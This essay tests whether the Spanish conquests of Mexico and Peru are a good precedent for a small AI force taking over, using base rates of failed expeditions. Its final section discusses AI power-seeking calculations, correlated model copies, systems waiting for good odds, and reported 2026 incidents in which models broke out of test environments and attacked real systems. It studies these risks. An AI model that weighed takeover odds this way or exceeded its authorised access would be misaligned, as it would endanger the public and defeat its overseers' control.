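Cortés's expedition was the third that Spaniards had sent from Cuba towards Mexico in three years. The first, in 1517, had about 110 men. Bow vs Musket's *The Spanish Conquest of Mexico, part 1* (2021) draws on the memoir of the soldier Bernal Díaz, who described a battle that killed more than fifty of the men. The captain had as many as twelve wounds, and only one soldier escaped unhurt. When the survivors stopped in Florida for water, local people attacked them too. The second expedition, in 1518, mainly traded and explored. Neither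 expedition had instructions to conquer, and the people who defeated the first were Maya, not Aztecs, so these voyages are not failed attacks on the Aztec empire.

The flight from Tenochtitlan in June 1520 is harder to leave out. If Cortés had died that night, everyone would list Mexico among the failures. He returned the next year with reinforcements from the coast, ships built for the lake around the city, and far more allies. It would be reasonable to count this as one failed attempt and one successful one, which makes the record against the two empires two successes in three attempts. Adding Pizarro's early voyages makes it two in five.

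Kokotajlo reasonably replies that Cortés still won the war despite his defeat in 1520, and that an AI system that failed at first might also get another chance. But Cortés could recover only because Tlaxcala sheltered him and more Spaniards kept arriving, so his recovery is weak evidence about a small force with no refuge or reinforcements.

Two successes in two attempts are weak evidence of the underlying success rate. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 16 to 100 per cent. The lower limit is about 16 per cent because, at a success rate of 15.8 per cent, two attempts would both succeed 2.5 per cent of the time (0.158 × 0.158), which is the usual cut-off for the lower end of such an interval. The two victories are therefore compatible both with a method that always works and with one that fails five times out of six.

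The larger list narrows the range considerably. The same method gives an interval of 13 to 51 per cent for 7 successes in 24 attempts, and 19 to 59 per cent for 9 in 24. Both intervals include Kokotajlo's 33 to 50 per cent but exclude reliable success, at least for expeditions in general. The intervals allow only for chance, and they assume that the expeditions are a random sample of independent attempts, which they are not.

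### How one expedition led to another

Kicza describes each conquered region as the base for the next expeditions. Spaniards went from Hispaniola to Puerto Rico, Jamaica and Cuba, from Cuba to Mexico, and from Mexico to Guatemala and Yucatán. The conquest of Peru likewise led to expeditions into Ecuador, Colombia, Bolivia, Chile and Argentina. If Cortés had died in 1520, Alvarado would not have marched to Guatemala with Mexican allies in 1524, so the conquests of Mexico and Guatemala are not fully independent successes.

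The famous successes also led to later failures. Kicza credits the victory over the Aztecs with a dramatic increase in the number of entradas over the next quarter of a century, and many of these went looking for another Mexico or Peru in places that had nothing comparable. De Soto used his share of the Inca treasure to pay for his march through the Southeast. Pizarro's victory also drew soldiers away from Montejo's second expedition, which helped to ruin it. Because some of the failures in the table would not have happened without the earlier successes, the overall success rate is a poor estimate of Cortés's chances when he sailed.

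A failed expedition could make the next attempt easier or harder. Pizarro's second voyage gave him the location of Tumbes and native boys to train as interpreters, and without these he would have been much less likely to succeed in 1532. Almagro's retreat from Chile made Valdivia's attempt harder.

Florida shows how much repeated failures in one region can affect the count. It accounts for five of the 17 strict failures. By the time De Soto obtained his commission, Florida had "confounded others before him", according to History News Network, and he was pleased to have the chance to do better. If Spaniards had given up on the region after Ponce de León, the strict rate would be 7 out of 20, or 35 per cent, even though no expedition would have been more capable. It is a separate question whether a defeat in Florida is good evidence about attacking an empire.

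No method corrects exactly for these connections. If the 24 expeditions carry about as much information as ten independent ones, three of which succeeded, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate would run from 7 to 65 per cent. Ten is only a guess, but the uncertainty is certainly larger than it would be for 24 independent expeditions.

### Expeditions missing from the record

Some expeditions are hard to find. Kicza mentions "a number of fiascos" in the jungles and plains beyond Peru without listing them. A contractor who obtained a capitulación then signed agreements with investors, shipowners, suppliers and the men themselves. Diego Fernández Sotelo wrote in 1989 that a huge number of these papers were still unexamined in the notarial archives of Spanish America. They could reveal forgotten expeditions, or show that some well-known ones were smaller or larger than their leaders claimed.

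Failed expeditions are probably more likely than successful ones to be missing from the records. A founder's descendants had good reason to preserve proof of what he had done, because they could use it to claim land, labour and pensions. A party that died in the forest left no town council to keep its papers. But survivors of failed expeditions also petitioned the king, their creditors sued, and officials wanted to know what had happened to the royal fifth. A company of more than 100 men could hardly vanish without anyone in the colony noticing, but a small party could, so lost records are a much bigger problem for a count that includes bands of thirty or forty.

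Many failed expeditions would have to be missing from the records for the successes to look like pure luck. At twenty failures per success, the seven strict successes would require 140 failures, and the table has 17. Even after adding the other known failures, more than a hundred companies of at least 100 Europeans would have to be missing, in a century for which José Luis Cortés counts only 75 royal contracts. Many expeditions had no contract, but it is hard to believe that so many are missing. The surviving records can't rule out a ratio of three or four to one, which would require far fewer missing failures.

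## Which failures count against the precedent

Seven of the 24 expeditions counted succeeded under the strict definition, but most of the 24 never went near an empire. A defender of the precedent can therefore argue that only attacks on large empires matter, and that the Spaniards won both. A critic can answer that nobody would have chosen that criterion without knowing that Mexico and Peru had fallen.

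### Where to draw the line

Kokotajlo defends his choice of cases by the size of the two empires. Size was a fact about the targets before Cortés landed, and it is relevant because the claim is about taking over something large. Expeditions whose men starved on the Texas coast don't seem to provide much evidence about that claim.

Kokotajlo started with two victories and then named a feature they shared. He could as easily have counted expeditions against every people with kings and regular tribute. That would add the K'iche' of Guatemala, conquered by Alvarado, and the Muisca of Colombia, conquered by Jiménez de Quesada. The record would then be four successes in four attempts instead of two in two, and the 95 per cent interval for the success rate would run from 40 to 100 per cent. If he also counted peoples whose chiefs ruled several towns, he would have to add Coosa, the Calusa and the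 provinces of Yucatán. De Soto and Luna gained nothing lasting from Coosa, the Calusa probably drove off Ponce de León, and the Montejos failed twice in Yucatán before they succeeded. The record would then be five successes in ten attempts.

Sociologists have the same problem with more recent events. Ragin (2023), in *Analytic Induction for Social Research*, uses the example of mass protests against austerity measures that the International Monetary Fund demanded from indebted countries. The countries that had such protests are easy to list, but those that might have had them and did not could be defined as all poor countries, only those with large debts, only those that had recently negotiated with the Fund, or only those that had accepted severe conditions. Each narrower definition seems more sensible than the last but leaves fewer cases to learn from.

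### When a failure is informative

In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) proposed that researchers choose negative cases, those in which the outcome of interest did not happen, only where it could have happened. They point out that Skocpol left the United States in 1900 out of her study of social revolutions. Her theory gives no reason to expect a revolution there, so the absence of one does not test it. Japan in the 1860s, which *Negative Case Selection* discusses, is more informative because foreign powers were threatening the old regime and no social revolution followed.

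Applying the principle to the entradas requires specifying the outcome. If the outcome is the capture of an empire, it was impossible in Florida, the Southeast and Chile, which had no empires, so the failures there don't count and Kokotajlo gets his score of two out of two. If the outcome is lasting rule over most of the people in one province, several of those failures do count.

Ponce de León's defeat in Florida counts against the precedent, although his party was small, because he was trying to settle near a powerful people with a capital and they drove him out. Narváez's failure counts in part, since he reached Apalachee with nearly 300 men and could not control even one village. Ayllón and Luna lost much of their food to shipwreck and storm before they could seriously try to conquer anyone, so their colonies are poor tests of Spanish military strength.

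The Southeast had no empire like the Inca one for de Soto to conquer, but he might have held a province. Apalachee fed his army for five months, and Coosa's chief already ruled other towns. His expedition therefore counts as a failed attempt to take a chiefdom, but it is not evidence about how hard it is to conquer an empire.

Southern Chile is the clearest case of a failure that counts against the precedent, because the Spaniards very nearly conquered it. Valdivia had already taken the country further north with fewer men, and most of the Spanish towns in Mapuche territory lasted more than forty years. To exclude this case, a defender of the precedent has to argue that conquest was impossible in a place the Spaniards seemed for decades to have conquered.

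The principle is less exact than it sounds. *Appendix F*, which explains the choice of cases in a study of economic nationalism, quotes the working rule. The researcher scores each possible cause, usually from 0 to 1, decides how high a score makes the outcome possible, and keeps cases in which at least one cause is clearly present. According to the appendix, someone else can always dispute the cutoff. In the study, the rule excluded hardly any cases, whether the cutoff was each variable's median or its average.

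Political centralisation would be hard to score in this way. The Incas belong at the top and the scattered family groups of the Mapuche near the bottom, with Coosa and the Muisca somewhere between. A cutoff between Coosa and the Muisca would give the Spaniards a perfect record against the societies above it, but the only apparent reason to put it exactly there is that it produces this result.

Scholars also disagree about the harm an irrelevant case does. Ragin worries that it makes a theory look better supported than it is. A poor country with no debts has neither the supposed cause nor the protest, so it counts as a confirmation in a correlation. *Appendix F* considers the opposite danger, that irrelevant cases hide a real relationship, and treats this as tolerable because any relationship that still shows up is probably stronger than it looks. Only this second danger arises with the entradas.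 Every commander had steel, so adding irrelevant failures, such as marches through empty forest, makes steel look less useful and unfairly weakens Kokotajlo's argument.

### Sorting the failures by cause

The table below sorts the 17 strict failures by main cause. Several had more than one cause, so the sorting is a judgement that a historian could dispute. For example, hunger and poisoned arrows both ruined Ojeda, and Ehinger died of an arrow wound while looking for a kingdom he never found.

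| Main cause | Expeditions | Evidence against the claim that modest advantages usually suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Armed resistance | Ojeda, Ponce de León, Montejo (1527 and 1531), Valdivia (1550) | Yes |
| Hunger, disease or shipwreck | Nicuesa, Ayllón, Narváez, Mendoza, Luna, Toledo | Partly |
| No rich state within reach | Ehinger, Hohermuth, Almagro, De Soto, Coronado, Gonzalo Pizarro | Mostly not |
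| Quarrels among Spaniards | None as the main cause | Yes, where they decided the result |

Defeats by armed resistance weaken the reliability claim most, by a standard Kokotajlo has accepted. In the comments on his essay, he wrote that Europe's slow conquest of Africa supports his argument if disease kept Europeans out. But if they had stayed healthy and failed for ordinary military or political reasons, he wrote, their victories in the Americas would look more like a fluke. Spain's defeats by the Mapuche fit the second case, since the Spaniards were healthy, experienced and well armed and lost for ordinary military reasons.

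Hunger is harder to judge because the inhabitants often caused it. The people around Santiago stopped planting maize so that Valdivia's men would have nothing to seize. The people of Aute burned their houses, and the Chiriguanos withdrew into the forest until Toledo ran out of food. These tactics worked against armies that the inhabitants could not easily beat in open battle, so such failures belong partly with the military defeats. The hurricane that sank Luna's ships was bad luck. It counts against the precedent if the question is how often expeditions succeeded, but it is not evidence about whether steel and horses could overcome the people of Alabama.

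Expeditions that found no rich state mostly show that the commander picked a poor target. Coronado took several Pueblo towns by force, and Almagro's men easily won their battle near the Itata. Both expeditions left because they did not want what they found. A defender of the precedent can reasonably set these failures aside when the question is whether a small force can beat a large state.

Kokotajlo cannot entirely set aside the expeditions that found nothing. He argues that the conquerors succeeded "despite" four handicaps, including knowing very little about the world they were invading. De Soto went to the Southeast, and Hohermuth stayed on the plains below the Muisca, because of the same ignorance. If Cortés deserves credit for winning without knowing where he was going, expeditions that failed for lack of that knowledge should count against the precedent.

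The same is true of quarrels, because disunity is another of the four handicaps. Cortés beat the army that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war without losing Peru. But Montejo lost soldiers to Peru when he needed them in Yucatán, Ayllón's colonists mutinied, and Nicuesa died after his own countrymen forced him out to sea. In Honduras, rival Spaniards from Mexico, Hispaniola and Panama fought over the country from 1524. Their quarrels delayed the end of the main conquest by years, to 1539, but did not save the inhabitants.

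The success rate depends on which expeditions are excluded. Excluding the six that found no rich state raises the strict rate from 29 per cent to 7 out of 18, or 39 per cent. Also excluding the six that hunger, disease or shipwreck ruined raises it to 7 out of 12, or 58 per cent. But these exclusions remove failures while keeping successes that met the same difficulties. Valdivia settled central Chile, which Almagro had rejected as a poor target. Jiménez de Quesada lost about four fifths of his men, largely to hunger and disease, and still won. Excluding those two successes as well leaves five in ten attempts, which is a high rate for such small armies but not a reliable one.

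### The same commanders in different places

Kokotajlo thinks experience explains much of the conquerors' success. Following experienced men from one expedition to another is a useful check, because their skill and equipment stayed roughly the same while the country changed.

De Soto rode with Pizarro in Peru and then took more than three times as many men to Florida as Pizarro had at Cajamarca. He kept his advantage in battle but could not reproduce the political result. The comparison does not isolate the reason, because the Southeast differed from Peru in several ways at once, lacking a single ruler, a treasury and large stores of food. De Soto had also been a subordinate in Peru, and he may have been a better captain than commander.

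Almagro and Valdivia make a better pair because both went to Chile within five years of each other. Both had been with Pizarro in Peru. Almagro had about 500 Spaniards and Valdivia about 150, and Valdivia faced people who had already seen one Spanish army leave. Valdivia stayed and Almagro did not, so neither numbers nor surprise can explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that Almagro was looking for treasure, while Valdivia was willing to grow wheat. But Valdivia could also wait for help from Peru, which the Spaniards held more firmly in 1541 than in 1536, so the comparison can't separate the effect of his patience from that of his better base.

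Valdivia survived in central Chile with very few men, but died in the south with far more under his command. Loss of skill probably doesn't explain this, though he had certainly become careless. The Incas had ruled the people of central Chile but not the Mapuche in the south, which fits the view that centralised societies were easier to take over. But the Mapuche had also had time to study the Spaniards, and Valdivia had scattered his soldiers among too many forts, either of which might explain his death.

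### Cortés in Honduras

Cortés himself made a disastrous march three years after Tenochtitlan fell. He had sent one of his captains, Cristóbal de Olid, to found a colony in Honduras, and Olid declared himself independent. Cortés sent a kinsman, Francisco de las Casas, to arrest him, heard only that Las Casas had been shipwrecked, and decided to go in person. He also wanted to look for mines and a passage between the oceans.

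Cortés left Mexico City in October 1524. Prescott, in his chapter on the years 1524 to 1526, puts the force at about 100 horsemen, 40 or 50 foot soldiers and 3,000 Mexican auxiliaries, and says Cortés also brought musicians, dancers and jugglers. He had a compass and a map that the people of Tabasco had given him. The country was so wet that the army built fifty bridges in less than a hundred miles. Villagers burned their houses before the column arrived, the guides ran away, and the men ate roots and berries. Many of the Mexicans starved. At one very wide river, the Spaniards were too tired and angry to build another bridge until the auxiliaries started work and shamed them into helping. The bridge took four days and a thousand tree trunks.

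Cortés had also brought the last Aztec emperor, Cuauhtémoc, because he was afraid to leave him in Mexico. Holding an earlier emperor had given Cortés control of the capital, but on this march holding Cuauhtémoc only gave him another thing to fear. An informer accused Cuauhtémoc of plotting to kill the Spaniards, and Cortés hanged him. Bernal Díaz, who was there, thought the execution unjust.

Cortés reached the coast ready to attack Olid's settlement by surprise, but learned that Las Casas had already had Olid beheaded. The colonists were starving, and a supply ship from Cuba probably saved both them and his men. He was planning to conquer Nicaragua when he received bad news from Mexico and returned, having conquered nothing in twenty months away.

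Cortés made this march to punish a Spaniard, and hardly anyone fought him, so it was not a failed conquest and cannot show whether he would have beaten the people of the region. But it shows that even a very able commander with horses and loyal allies could nearly lose his army where he could not feed it. The hunger on Narváez's expedition in Florida is therefore weaker evidence that he was incompetent than it first appears.

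Cortés's defeat of Narváez in Mexico in 1520 is the comparison that best supports Kokotajlo's belief in skill. Narváez landed with a force about twice the size of Cortés's. Kokotajlo notes that Cortés left 200 men in Tenochtitlan and marched to the coast with the rest, so the odds against him were probably more than three to one. Both sides had steel, horses and guns, and neither technology nor disease can explain the result. That leaves surprise, leadership and the mood of Narváez's men, who afterwards joined Cortés's army. Still, it was one surprise attack on fellow Spaniards, who could easily change sides. Narváez's later failure in Florida doesn't confirm that he was the worse commander either, because De Soto prepared much more carefully and failed there too.

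### Necessary, sufficient and merely helpful

A condition is necessary for conquest if no expedition succeeds without it, and sufficient if every expedition that has it succeeds. Failures are evidence about whether a condition is sufficient. Ragin writes that a researcher who has found what the successes share can then look for cases that also share it but ended differently. Many of the 17 failed expeditions had steel weapons and experienced men, so these were not sufficient for conquest.

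The failures cannot show whether the Spanish advantages were necessary, because the list includes no small force that attacked a large state without steel or horses. The closest case is Tlaxcala, which was hostile to the Aztecs before Cortés came but had not overthrown them. This suggests that the Spaniards added something important.

A condition can make an outcome much more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it. Sekhon (2004) makes this point in *Quality Meets Quantity* about Geddes's test of Skocpol's theory, in which only one of eight military defeats led to a revolution. He finds that Geddes's data support the theory if it means that foreign threats make revolution more likely, even if they do not usually cause one. He adds that Geddes's criticism of how Skocpol chose her cases still stands. Similarly, the entradas' success rate of 29 per cent shows that Spanish advantages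 were not always enough, but it could still be many times the rate for similar bands without those advantages.

Writers usually cite allies, epidemics and political centralisation to explain why some expeditions succeeded and others failed. All three were present in both Mexico and Peru. Three conditions, each present or absent, can combine in eight ways, and the two empires are examples of only one, so comparing them cannot show which condition mattered. James Fearon argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that analysts with few cases and many variables must rely on counterfactuals, which are arguments about what would have happened under different conditions. Kokotajlo's estimate of Cortés's chances without smallpox is one such argument. Seawright cautions more generally that, on many modern definitions of causation, comparing cases has no built-in connection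 with finding causes.

Other expeditions help a little to show how much disease mattered. Epidemics were clearly not sufficient for conquest, because the Mapuche lost a huge share of their people and kept fighting. Kokotajlo suggested looking at Europe after the Black Death. He predicted that small bands of outsiders had mostly not seized power there, and agreed that if they often had, it would be good evidence that disease was really important. The test is sensible but imperfect, because the plague killed potential conquerors as readily as everyone else. He also came to think that the American empires had lost closer to half their people than nine tenths by the time the Spaniards took over, which would make disease a smaller part of the explanation.

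Having local allies is hard to treat as a precondition for success, because whether a commander had them depended partly on what he did. Nearly every commander found people who already had enemies and might have become allies. The chief Dulchanchellin offered to help Narváez against the Apalachee, and several chiefs offered De Soto food and warriors. A defender of the precedent who blames these failures on a lack of allies is treating part of the failure as an outside cause.

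Centralisation existed before the Spaniards arrived, which makes it a better candidate, but conquest did not require it. Northern Yucatán was divided among some sixteen to twenty-four provinces, and the younger Montejo conquered it with help from the Xiu. The Spaniards also took Panama and central Chile, where they had no empire to take over.

### Does "a divided empire" explain the record?

One compromise is that modest advantages are enough against a divided empire but often fail elsewhere. Its fit with the Spanish expeditions is, alone, very weak evidence for it, because it was built from their results. It fits Mexico and Peru, and it can be stretched to the Muisca, who had two rival rulers, and to the K'iche', whose Kaqchikel neighbours helped Alvarado. It also accounts for the failures in Florida and southern Chile.

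Limiting the precedent to "divided" societies excludes almost none of the failures, because those societies were divided too. Casqui was at war with Pacaha, Coosa had a rebellious province, and the Xiu hated their neighbours the Cocom. Some Mapuche communities carried baggage for the Spaniards while others were killing Valdivia. A historian who looks for divisions after a conquest will always find them, and would have found just as many if the conquest had failed.

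Restricting the precedent to empires has some basis in how the Spaniards operated, not only in where they won. They were already seizing rulers and governing through them in the Canary Islands and the Caribbean before anyone in Spain had heard of Montezuma. This method works best where many people obey one ruler and already pay him tribute. Someone who understood that in 1521 could have predicted that a large kingdom would fall faster than a region of independent villages, and the conquests of Peru and the Muisca would then have borne this out. However, nobody seems to have written the prediction down.

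There are too few cases to say that the combination is sufficient. Four successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 40 per cent, and the attempts were not independent. The Spaniards came close to losing even against divided empires, at Tenochtitlan in 1520 and Cuzco in 1536.

A fair test of the theory needs a kingdom that didn't help suggest it. The Itza of northern Guatemala, like the Aztecs, had their capital on an island in a lake. Cortés visited them peacefully on his way to Honduras. They killed two Spanish parties in 1622 and stayed independent until 1697, when the governor of Yucatán took the capital after a short battle. The quick victory fits the theory, but by then Spanish colonies surrounded the Itza, and the attackers were no longer a small band far from help.

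Cambodia is a harder case for the argument from Cortés and Pizarro. In 1596 a small party of Spanish and Portuguese adventurers from Manila joined a struggle over the Cambodian throne, killed the king, and later helped to install a rival who favoured them. In 1599 their enemies massacred most of the Europeans there. Like Peru, Cambodia had a court and a succession dispute, and the adventurers used much the same method as Pizarro. But Cambodia also had guns and long experience of foreigners, so the adventurers may not have had even a modest advantage. A defender who excludes Cambodia for that reason should say how large an advantage the argument requires before looking at the next case.

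## What a low success rate would mean for AI takeover

Even if most small forces that try to take over a much larger society fail, the danger could still be serious, because one success in many attempts is enough if nobody can reverse the result. The Aztecs nearly destroyed Cortés's army in June 1520, but he came back the next year, and Spain then ruled Mexico for three centuries.

### The repeated-attempts calculation

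If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are also independent, so that the result of one tells you nothing about the next, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the success rate *p* is 5 per cent and the number of attempts *n* is 20, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 64 per cent. At the same rate, fourteen attempts are enough to make at least one success more likely than not.

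The entradas did better than 5 per cent, with a strict success rate of 29 per cent. At that rate, three attempts on the same target would also give about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. Northern Yucatán fell to the third expedition. Florida and the Southeast held out against five, which would happen about 18 per cent of the time at a 29 per cent success rate.

A defender of the precedent can therefore give up the reliability claim and still have an argument. But the possibility claim alone isn't enough, because it means only that *p* is above zero. If *p* were one in 100,000, twenty attempts would have about a one in 5,000 chance of producing a takeover. The argument needs a *p* that is small but not tiny, and a fairly large *n*. The Spanish record doesn't provide either number for AI, since nobody knows how to convert the odds of horsemen defeating the K'iche' into the odds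 of an AI defeating a modern state.

It is also unclear what should count as an attempt. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes local from global vulnerability. Humans are only locally vulnerable to an AI system that might be able to manipulate its own training to preserve its goals but has no way to escape or seize power. They are globally vulnerable once a failure to control AI systems has a real chance of leading to a complete loss of human control. Only attempts made under global vulnerability belong in *n*, so *n* could stay at zero for years even if AI systems misbehave often. Carlsmith expects the default path to superintelligent AI to lead to some kind of global vulnerability.

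### Attempts that fail for the same reason

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the attempts are independent. Twenty copies of one AI model are more like one conquistador trying the same plan twenty times than like twenty different conquistadors. Carlsmith points out that copies of a model are highly correlated in whether they are aligned, meaning whether they have the goals their makers intended. He thinks some of this correlation probably persists between successive generations of a model, and between models that different companies train by similar methods. If such systems also share blind spots, a defence that stops one may stop the others.

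Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the world's defences have a weakness that lets each attempt succeed half the time, and a 90 per cent chance that no attempt can work. Any single attempt then has a 5 per cent chance of success, as before. But twenty attempts have only about a 10 per cent chance of producing a takeover, because they all fail if the weakness doesn't exist.

Failures can also change the odds of later attempts. The table shows how much this matters when the first attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success in every case.

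| Assumption about twenty attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 5% chance | 64% |
| The chance falls by a tenth after each failure | 36% |
| The chance halves after each failure | 10% |
| The chance rises by a tenth after each failure | 96% |
| A 10% chance of a hole that gives even odds, otherwise none can work | 10% |
| All twenty succeed or fail together | 5% |

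The same initial success rate can therefore lead to almost any estimate of the risk of AI takeover, depending on whether attackers or defenders learn more from a failure. Attackers do learn, as Pizarro did from his failed second voyage.

Correlation can also hurt the defenders, because copies that want the same thing can work together, which might turn twenty weak attempts into one strong one. The conquistadors often fought one another instead. Carlsmith adds that even copies of one model might not cooperate, because each could want power for itself.

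### A system that expects to fail

An AI system might also decline to try. Carlsmith treats "going rogue", or seeking power in ways the system's makers did not intend, as a choice between the system's best rogue plan and its best alternative. Besides the odds of success, the choice depends on how satisfied the system is with the alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it dislikes a failed attempt.

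His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal, and live abroad under a false name. She might decide against it because she likes her job, thinks stealing is wrong, or is afraid of the police.

Low odds of success should strongly discourage a system from attempting a takeover. Let *p* be the probability of success, and let *G* be what the system would gain from success compared with its best alternative, minus whatever it dislikes about the steps needed to achieve it. Let *L* be what it would lose by failing. The attempt is worth making only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. At even odds, the gain has to exceed the loss. At 5 per cent, it has to be more than nineteen times the loss. A system that calculates this way will make few attempts when *p* is low,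 so a defender of the precedent can't simply assume both a low *p* and a large number of attempts, *n*.

A low success rate would be a problem for anyone who uses the conquistadors to argue that AI takeover is more likely. According to Carlsmith, the classic argument assumes a system so powerful that it could take over the world easily and by many routes. Such a system has little need to consider failure, and it can choose another route if it dislikes one. Kokotajlo wanted to show that a much weaker system could be dangerous. But a weaker system has a significant chance of failing, which gives it a reason to behave that the all-powerful one lacks. It may also have a good lawful alternative, since a very capable AI that could own property might get much of what it wanted by selling its work.

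Yet the conquistadors kept coming despite poor odds, which Carlsmith's framework explains quite well. Many recruits had gained nothing from an earlier entrada, and their best alternative was poverty and debt, so they had little to lose. An AI system that expected its makers to shut it down or retrain it whatever it did might be in a similar position. With *L* close to zero, even a tiny chance of success would be worth taking.

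Other commanders misjudged the odds. De Soto already had wealth and a reputation, and he risked both on a region where three commanders had already failed. Carlsmith assumes for simplicity that the AI system weighs its options rationally, but a badly calibrated system might attempt a takeover when it should not. This would increase the number of attempts, but most of the extra ones would have poor odds of success.

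### Did failures warn anyone in the Americas?

If failures put defenders on their guard, a long series of failures should make a later success less likely. In the Americas, failed expeditions only sometimes put defenders on their guard, partly because news often did not travel from one people to another. The Incas, for example, had not heard of the fall of Mexico.

A warning could do little good even when it arrived. West of the Aztecs lived the Tarascans, a powerful people who had long fought them. Aztec envoys told them about the Spaniards, but an article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC suggests that the Tarascans did not look into the report properly because the two states were on such bad terms. Their ruler, Tangáxuan, submitted to Spain the year after Tenochtitlan fell, and in 1530 Spaniards burned him to death while trying to find his gold. According to the article, Cortés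 probably could not have won if 40,000 Tarascan archers had arrived during the siege of Tenochtitlan. That is a guess, but the Tarascans' distrust was reasonable, since they could not easily tell whether an old enemy asking for an army was telling the truth.

People learned faster from their own battles. Hayadan's *The collapse of the Aztec Empire*, a summary of the same article, notes that the Aztecs worked out how to fight horses and cannon-armed ships. They learned this during the war that destroyed them, while the Apalachee had eleven years between Narváez's expedition and De Soto's, and the Mapuche had decades.

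Manco Inca's warning reached Chile, but his advice was for dealing with treasure hunters like Almagro, and Valdivia was prepared to grow wheat. A failed attempt is good evidence about how to stop similar attempts, but it may reveal little about how to stop a different kind.

The Spaniards usually knew more about earlier expeditions than the people they attacked. With AI, the defenders might be better informed. An AI company can read the full record of what its system did, replay the episode with small changes, and tell its competitors what it found. A system that fails and is retrained may have no way to pass on what it learned, although later models could read published accounts of the failure.

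### Warning signs and the incidents of 2026

People who worry about AI takeover often accept that there would be some warning signs, but doubt that anyone could act on them in time. They compare a takeover to a revolution, in which discontented people mostly avoid hopeless attacks on the government, then rise very quickly once they see that enough others will join them. A large population of AI systems might likewise behave well for years while companies gave them more work, money and machinery to run. A few would cause trouble, but the world would keep using AI because it was profitable.

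If this is right, the repeated-attempts calculation models the wrong danger. A patient system would wait until it had an 80 per cent chance of success and try once, instead of making twenty attempts at 5 per cent each, so there would be no earlier failed takeovers for anyone to learn from. However, every system that might give the plan away would also need the self-control to wait, and the Mapuche leader Lautaro's inability to hold an army together for long suggests that this would be difficult.

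Several AI systems caused trouble in 2026, but none was attempting a takeover. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (30 July 2026) reports that some Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests before their release. OpenAI made similar disclosures. Anthropic's models were supposed to attack a simulation, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

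The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, that an internal research model attacked other organisations' systems, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The same outside partner had built all the tests. This is a small example of why attempts by AI systems are unlikely to be independent, since one mistake exposed several models and one of them did much the same thing four times.

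Anthropic judged the actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, and sometimes they tried to end the task. Each incident involved a single copy, which did not try to coordinate with others or hide its actions. A takeover would require almost the opposite behaviour. Less reassuringly, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of harm. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it published that record so that others could check the assessment.

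The incidents did work as warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier, a program that checks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched its recent internal tests for other escapes and found that models had used several faults in the setup, but none of these had led to a break-in to outside systems. In October, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, and that Anthropic had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

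Carlsmith would call most of these measures option control, because they limit what a system can do, rather than motivation control, which changes what it wants. Option control can work quickly, and if all copies of a system would misbehave in the same way, it may stop them all at once. But it depends on someone noticing the problem, and these models were not hiding it. The response is good evidence that a company can learn from careless systems, but much weaker evidence that it would catch one planning to take over.

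### The analogy in 2025 and 2026

Not everyone who compares AI with the conquest is predicting a takeover, and the comparisons need different things from the Spanish record.

A 2026 newspaper column on HeraldNet compares people who read about AI today with Europeans who could judge the New World only by adventurers' reports. The adventurers had a strong incentive to exaggerate, because exciting reports helped fund the next voyage. The misleading letters that De Soto showed his men strongly support this comparison, which doesn't depend on either the possibility claim or the reliability claim.

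Fleischer (2025), in *The Age of Discovery, seen from Seville*, compares the conquerors with the people leading the AI race, not with the machines. He credits Europe's success to better ships and weapons, deep capital markets, and a belief in its own superiority, and he sees the same combination in today's AI leaders. He doesn't argue that AI will take over, but his explanation of Europe's success depends on something like the reliability claim, because these advantages explain that success only if the people who had them usually won. Narváez and the Welsers' commanders had much the same advantages and failed.

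A cruder version of the analogy compares humanity facing AI to people with sticks facing guns. It relies on the reliability claim and drops Kokotajlo's premise that the Spaniards' advantage was modest. One objection is that it mistakes the cause of the danger. On this view, Europeans conquered because they wanted land and wealth, and disease killed more people than guns did, whereas an AI system doesn't want territory and acts only when someone gives it a task. The point about disease is fair. The point about motive is weaker, because a system given a harmless task can still do harm while carrying it out. This is roughly what happened in the 2026 tests, where the models were only trying to finish their exercises.

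*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a different precedent, the coup of 11 September 1973, in which the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. The paper uses the coup to illustrate that an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful group with other aims, with little warning and little chance of reversal. Its argument requires only that such a takeover be possible, and the coup shows that it is for human plotters. The coup is less useful as evidence about small forces, because the armed forces were already the strongest organisation in the country. It is more like a takeover by AI systems that people have already put in charge of weapons than like Cortés landing with 500 men.

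The Chilean case also bears on whether a failed attempt protects its target from later ones. In June 1973 a tank regiment in Santiago rebelled, and loyal troops under General Carlos Prats put the rebellion down the same day. Despite this warning, Allende's government fell within eleven weeks. By then Prats had resigned, and his successor, Augusto Pinochet, joined the coup. Political scientists keep lists of coup attempts that include the failures, and these lists give a far better base rate for seizures of power from within than the entradas do.
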